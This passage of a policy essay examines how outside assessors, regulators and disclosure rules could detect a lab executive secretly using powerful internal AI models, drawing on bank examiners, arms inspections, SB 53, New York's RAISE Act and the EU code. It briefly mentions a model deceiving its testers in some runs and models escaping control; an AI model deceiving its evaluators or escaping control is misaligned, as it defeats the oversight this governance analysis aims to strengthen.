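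The same right to compare versions lets an overseer check the redactions. In a March review, METR (2026) read an unredacted report on one of Anthropic's models and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether the stated reasons were sound.

### Is METR a real check?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence standards for financial auditors.

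METR cannot stop a training run or order Anthropic to produce a document, but it can raise an alarm. If Anthropic suddenly removed METR's team, METR could announce that it had lost access, and the board, investors and officials would want to know why. A chief executive with something to hide would therefore do better to let the assessors keep their access and move the sensitive project into a compartment they didn't know existed.

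Assessors depend on employees willing to tell them where to look. OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact after a dispute about how he communicated with METR. The dismissal may have made such employees harder to find.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, suggests another protection, which is for evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can evaluate the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody else can tell whether they investigated carefully or went easy on the lab. Heavy redaction weakens this protection, and the most secure labs will have the most to redact.

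### Auditors by December 31

Outside scrutiny is also becoming a political commitment. On September 29, 2026, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises. On December 3, the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

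The auditors will start work with few standards to audit against. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027. Anthropic wrote in September that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and it planned to propose by December 15 how governments could support them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions that its staff contributed to an earlier attempt, AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. Cotra doubts that auditing is the right model yet, because labs' safety claims are too vague to confirm or refute.

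Anthropic describes its pledge under the accord as a commitment to work with "auditors or evaluators", so its existing arrangements may already satisfy the pledge. Each company also hires its own auditor, a weakness shared by financial auditing. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services, which gave Andersen good reason to keep Enron happy.

### Examiners inside the banks

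Anthropic compares its METR team to the resident examiners who work inside large American banks, but bank examiners have firmer legal backing. They have legal authority to see a bank's records, and obstructing them can be a crime. A bank can't remove them, and those from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) work for a federal regulator funded by compulsory fees. Examiners' findings are normally confidential, which shows that strong oversight and secrecy can coexist.

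JPMorgan Chase withheld information from federal bank examiners despite their legal authority. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 65 examiners at the bank in 2012, when the bank's traders in London lost about $6.2 billion on complex bets on companies' credit. Senate investigators found that the bank had left the trades out of some of its regular reports to the OCC and had given examiners misleading information. The examiners had also overlooked warning signs in the reports they did receive.

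Examiners can also become too sympathetic to the banks they supervise. In 2009 a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors deferred too much to banks and were reluctant to speak up. Carmen Segarra, one of its examiners at Goldman Sachs, later said that her superiors pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's conflict-of-interest policy and then fired her in 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. The New York Fed denied her account, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right about Goldman's policy.

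Bank regulators try to limit such sympathy by rotating examiners, and American law makes senior examiners wait a year before taking a job at a bank they supervised. Both rules would suit AI assessors. The waiting period would also improve security, because many of the secrets an assessor could take to a rival lab would be out of date after a year.

### Inspectors and covered machines

Arms inspectors have long had to look for forbidden weapons without learning legitimate secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another member's territory. Under a procedure called *managed access*, the inspected country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical tests to checking whether listed substances are present, and it can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of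 rooms instead of searching them all. If it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it is not hiding a violation.

This model is attractive for AI labs, but its hardest version, a short-notice inspection of this kind, is untested. No country requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a search that found nothing would have embarrassed the accuser.

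After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told United Nations inspectors that it had never had a biological weapons programme. It presented a factory that had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin as an animal-feed plant, and inspectors visited the site but did not prove otherwise for years. They made progress by tracing, through foreign suppliers, Iraq's imports of material for growing bacteria, which far exceeded what its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted to an offensive programme in July 1995, and to filling weapons with biological agents after a senior official defected that August.

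Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection operation to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. A lab could reasonably fear the same from an assessor with close ties to a government. The supplier records suggest a partial answer to the first problem. Electricity bills and chip purchases could show an overseer that a lab is doing more computing than it has described, without revealing its methods.

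### Secrets told to a few members of Congress

Overseers may be unable to act on what they learn if only a few trusted people are briefed. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Bush administration told only a few members of Congress that it was intercepting some Americans' communications without court warrants. One was Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. In July 2003 he wrote to Vice-President Dick Cheney that he could not consult his staff or a lawyer, and so felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a copy in a sealed envelope. The public learned of the programme from The New York Times in December 2005.

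The administration could say it had informed Congress, even though Rockefeller had neither the technical knowledge nor the freedom to challenge it. If a lab briefed one independent director on a secret model and forbade that director to consult an engineer, the director would be in the same position.

A later Senate investigation had expert staff but worked on the premises of the agency it was investigating. In 2009 the committee began studying how the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had interrogated prisoners. The CIA insisted that the staff read its files in a building it leased, on computers it supplied. According to the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, CIA personnel removed about 900 documents or pages from the system in 2010. In 2014 the agency's own inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files. The staff nevertheless completed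 a report of about 6,700 pages, and the committee published a long summary. Their success depended on having years to work and a committee that could publicly accuse the CIA of interfering.

### Vetted people, on the lab's premises

Labs could draw assessors from a pool that somebody else has vetted. Government clearances would be the strictest form of vetting, but they would let officials decide who may oversee a company. A separate body could instead check assessors' finances, foreign ties and past employment, and consider a lab's objections to particular people. If the chief executive alone could reject an assessor, the lab would end up with assessors who tend to agree with its leadership.

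If assessors worked only inside the lab's building, break-ins at an organisation like METR would pose much less risk. Assessors would read sensitive files there and take out only notes that the lab had checked for secrets. But METR's team at Anthropic uses company equipment, as the Senate staff used the CIA's. Assessors would be better protected if they had their own computers, which would stay in the building, have no outside connection and be inaccessible to the lab's staff.

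Assessors also don't have to read everything, if they can choose what to read. In an invented example, a lab has 100 projects, and five contain traces of a scheme that an assessor would recognise. The lab agrees to open 20. If the lab picks them, it can leave out all five. If the assessors pick 20 at random, they have a 68 per cent chance of opening at least one of the five. Over four visits, with a new random draw each time, the chance rises to about 99 per cent. By then the same assessors would have seen about 59 of the projects, which would be a serious exposure if one of them were a spy. Sending a different team on each visit would limit each assessor to 20 projects.

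The example assumes that the list of projects is complete. Assessors could test this by adding up the computing power used by the listed projects and comparing the total with what the data centres supplied. A large gap would suggest that the list was incomplete. Assessors could still miss a scheme that needed so little computing power that the gap looked like a rounding error.

### Answers without the evidence

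Some questions can be answered without a person reading any secret material. Nuclear scientists have developed devices called *information barriers* to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead's plutonium without revealing the warhead's design. The device measures the radiation and shows only a green or red light. The host country worries that the device might record secrets, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it. The two sides can address both worries by designing the device together and building several copies. The inspectors then choose at random which copy to use and which to take apart.

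A lab could do something similar with a program that reads its records inside an enclave. An assessor might ask whether anyone had run the strongest model in the past month without guardrails and without a second person's approval, and receive only a yes or no. Both sides could read the program's source code beforehand and check its fingerprint, as outside key holders would.

Each yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, so a hundred answers could leak at most 100 bits, enough for about 20 letters. Nobody could steal a model that way, although a single bit can matter if it confirms that a promising technique works. The lab would need to agree to each question in advance, and an assessor can't ask about a scheme that nobody has imagined. The answers would also be worthless if an executive had switched off the record-keeping.

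These automatic answers are best suited to routine checks, which would leave assessors more time to follow up whatever looks odd. If they find evidence of misuse by the chief executive, it may well fall into a category the lab can redact. METR has the right to tell the public that something was redacted, but someone with the power to act also needs to see the redacted material. An assessor's contract could guarantee that the unredacted report goes to independent directors, who would be free to discuss it with their own lawyer and engineer.

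## What can a secure lab safely disclose?

Independent directors who read an assessor's full report can question the chief executive. Employees, regulators and voters also need some idea of what a lab's leaders can do with its models. A lab can tell them a good deal about how capable its model is, who uses it for what, and who could stop those users, without helping a thief run the model or build one like it. It could therefore keep its methods secret while disclosing how much power it has, much as Kokotajlo proposed.

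### Sorting the secrets

| Information | Value to a thief | Value to an overseer | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very high | High for testing, but only in place | Vetted assessors, on the lab's machines |
| Training methods | High for a rival with chips and engineers | Moderate, mainly for finding secret loyalties | Vetted assessors, on site |
| Capability levels | Low to moderate | High | Everyone in outline, regulators and assessors in detail |
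| Safety results | Low, except for working attacks | High | Everyone in summary, regulators and assessors in full |
| Rules the lab trains the model to follow | Almost none | High | Everyone |
| Incidents | High until the lab fixes the flaw, then low | High | Directors, regulators and assessors within days, staff and the public after repairs |
| Who may use unreleased models for what | Low for the rules, high for the names | Very high | Everyone for the rules and numbers, directors and assessors for the names |

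Weights are the easiest to handle, because assessors can test a model without removing it from the lab. Training methods are harder, since an auditor looking for a secret loyalty may need the training data. But a regulator doesn't need the training details if a trustworthy assessor has read them and can report what they contain.

Capability levels are harder to disclose safely because the information that helps overseers also helps thieves. Suppose a lab announces that an unreleased model can break into most company networks without human help. A legislator learns why access to the model matters. A rival learns that such a model is possible and which lab to steal it from, though not how to train one. Exact scores and test transcripts would help the rival further but add little for the legislator, so the lab could publish the general capability level and show the rest to regulators and assessors.

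Some safety results are also safer to disclose than others. If a model deceived its testers in 3 per cent of runs, publishing that figure gives a thief almost no help. But attackers could use a published method for getting past the model's safeguards until the lab has blocked it.

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish the rules they train their public models to follow. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that labs often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. The published rules may therefore not describe the model a lab's leaders use. A lab should also disclose how many people can use versions without those rules, and for what purposes.

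Information about access is the most useful for detecting insider capture. Publishing the names of people with unrestricted access is dangerous because it would show a foreign intelligence service whom to recruit. Publishing the number of these people and the rules for access is much safer. Employees can also compare published rules with what they see. If the rules allow only engineering and safety research, an engineer who finds the model being used to plan how to influence a regulator knows that something is wrong without seeing the rest of the scheme.

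### Apollo's argument about hidden use

*Internal deployment* is the use of an AI system only within the company that developed it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, Apollo Research, April 2025) argues that such use could hide a concentration of power. Outsiders can test a public model, and they can usually see a company building data centres. But if AI systems speed up research by finding better software, a lab could advance quickly without buying noticeably more hardware.

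The study describes a hypothetical executive who, along with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next model. They may begin with harmless tasks and drift into using the model for personal ends. Like Forethought, the study predicts that a capable model will replace the subordinates such abuse normally needs, which will also eliminate the paper trail they would leave. Regulators could not react in time even if they had the authority, because the company would make decisions faster than they could investigate.

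Stix and colleagues write that this accumulation of power could be "virtually impossible to detect from the outside". That seems too strong if it means outsiders couldn't find out that powerful internal models exist, because by November 2026 the public knew about such models at Anthropic and OpenAI from employees, a break-in and a mathematical proof. The claim is more convincing if it is about how people use the models, since none of those sources fully revealed who was using them or why.

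The study's remedy is *targeted transparency*, which means giving detailed information to selected people. A lab would write a policy on who may use each internal model and for what, and an oversight board would enforce it. Before or when internal use began, the board would share a description of the model's capabilities and safety tests with two groups:

- Staff with access to the model, who might otherwise not know what it can do or how the company plans to use it.
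- A government agency, which in high-stakes cases would also receive the usage policy, the safety case and emergency plans, and might be able to veto some decisions.

The public would learn only about the safeguards, such as whether an oversight board exists and who sits on it. Stix and colleagues want to avoid encouraging a race. They suggest that governments could reward cooperative labs with better security or access to energy.

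Telling staff about the model before they use it is clearly better than leaving them to guess. But the study also recommends narrowing access as models become more capable, so fewer employees would be told as the danger grew. A government veto would add a check on the chief executive, but it would also give officials another way to pressure the lab. Telling all staff and the public roughly what the model can do would reduce both problems, because neither the executive nor the officials could keep its existence secret.

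### What the law requires

California's AI transparency act, SB 53, explicitly covers internal use. Most of its duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses much of the same wording. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

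The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code on general-purpose AI (GPAI) that companies can follow to comply with the European Union's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the law.

| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement powers a year later |
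| Reports on internal use | Confidential summaries of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | A general description of safety processes, with a detailed report only when a model goes on the market |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
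| What companies may withhold from the public | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The same | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

The two state acts leave a large gap on insider capture. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. A chief executive personally directing a model to outmanoeuvre the board fits none of these descriptions, so the quarterly summary need not mention it. Both definitions also exclude lawful federal government activity, and California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts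 with a federal contract.

Both state acts have a similar gap for theft. They count stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death, injury or some other catastrophic harm. A lab that discovers a foreign copy of its strongest model might not have to report it. The EU code requires labs to report a serious breach, including stolen weights, within five days.

The code also comes closer to recognising insider capture. It lists senior management among possible insider threats and includes concentration of power among the risks companies should consider, but the companies assess those risks themselves.

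### Does anyone check what companies withhold?

When a company redacts a document that California or New York law requires it to publish, it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the original for five years. Neither state's law assigns anyone to compare the published version with the original. State attorneys general can seek penalties for false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they would first need a reason to suspect one. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. New York's limit rises to $3 million after the first violation.

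California considered stricter rules before amending SB 53. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, the amendments replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries, reduced the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York later replaced much of its bill with text similar to California's but kept several original provisions.

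European officials are better placed to check, because the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, receives the full report on each model a company puts on the market. The company may redact only what national security laws require. For an American lab those are mainly American laws, so the United States government could still keep something from Europe. Since August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has also had the power to demand information and access to models.

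These European reports would be valuable to a spy. They may summarise new architectures or training techniques that greatly improve efficiency, and they outline how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. An overseer concerned about the abuse of power needs little of this information. The AI Office could reduce the risk of theft by reading the most sensitive parts at the lab.

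Kwon and Casper identify three weaknesses in the rules on internal use. First, neither state act defines what counts as using a model "extensively" within a company. Second, companies decide for themselves which changes to a model are large enough to report, although many small changes can add up to a much more capable system. Third, regulators can't easily discover an internal model that nobody has told them about, and the states receive summaries without the supporting evidence.

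The two researchers wrote in January, before New York finished its law. The state's new AI office can add reporting and publication requirements, and might use that power to ask for evidence or for information about who uses internal models. New York also requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their models.

### Could disclosure backfire?

News of a breakthrough can make rivals work faster and attract spies who didn't already know which lab to target. These are good reasons to leave out technical details and to delay a public announcement while the lab improves its security. They are weaker reasons for never making one, because labs already publicise unreleased models when it suits them, as Anthropic did with its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That announcement revealed a good deal to competitors about the model's abilities but did not disclose who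 else could use it.

An accurate summary can also mislead. The EU code tries to prevent this by requiring at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. If a model misbehaves in a tenth of its runs, five samples have only a 41 per cent chance of including an example. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and fifty would raise the chance to more than 99 per cent.

The company also makes the random choice of transcripts, so it could cheat. To prevent this, it could first give the regulator a digital fingerprint of every test transcript and then let the regulator choose which ones to read. The company could not then alter or replace an embarrassing transcript without being detected. An assessor inside the lab would still have to look for tests the company left off the list.

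Confidential reports may also reach too few people. California must limit access to the internal-use summaries to officials with a specific need to know, and both states exempt the summaries from public-records laws. If those officials lack technical expertise, they could be as helpless as Senator Rockefeller was after his secret briefings. Reporting to two states means a lab has to convince two offices, but it also gives spies another place to steal the reports from.

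### A model that speeds up research

Stix and colleagues use a calculation to show why the timing of disclosure matters. They assume that better algorithms normally make AI training three times as efficient each year, and that a powerful internal system raises this to nine times. Half a year at the new rate multiplies efficiency by 9<sup>1/2</sup>, or 3, so the lab makes a year's normal progress in six months.

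Under the state rules, a regulator might wait three months for a summary, and in that time the lab would make as much progress as it used to make in six. The lab would not have to give the AI Office a detailed report until it put the model on the market, and it would not have to tell the public anything.

A better schedule would start before the lab used the model for real work. It could apply whenever either the lab or its embedded assessors estimated that a model had made research at least 1.5 times as fast. Relying only on the lab's estimate would not be enough, because a company can choose its measure or wording to stay just below a threshold.

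| When | Who would be told | What they would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before use begins | Independent directors and embedded assessors | The estimated speed-up, full safety results, planned uses, computing power and the names of everyone with access |
| The day use begins | All staff | That the model exists, roughly what it can do, which teams may use it for what, and how to report a breach |
| Within 72 hours | Regulators | Detailed capability and safety results, the usage rules, the number of people with unrestricted access and the assessors' comments |
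| Within 30 days | The public | The approximate speed-up, the main dangers, the usage rules, the number of people with unrestricted access and the kinds of information withheld |
| Every month afterwards | Independent directors and embedded assessors | Records of use and every change to the access list |

The notices to staff and the public would never include the weights, the training recipe or the names of people with access. News that thousands of employees know will probably reach a reporter within the month, so the staff notice should contain nothing that would be dangerous if published.

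Sometimes 30 days would be too short, for instance if the lab had found a serious security flaw. The independent directors could then postpone the public notice by another month, but the chief executive could not do so alone. The lab would still have to tell regulators and assessors on time, and the assessors could later disclose publicly that the notice had been delayed.

If the chief executive restricted the model to six people, the directors would know who the six were and what they planned to do. Staff would know that only one small team had access, and within a month the public would know that the team had six members. The chief executive might have a good explanation, but would have to give it while others could still object.

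A chief executive could also try to keep the model off the schedule. That would be hard if the model sped up the whole lab's research, because many researchers would notice the results and assessors could see the computing power it used. A model that six people used only for political strategy might leave neither sign. Assessors would then have to find it in usage records or hear about it from someone who had helped train it.
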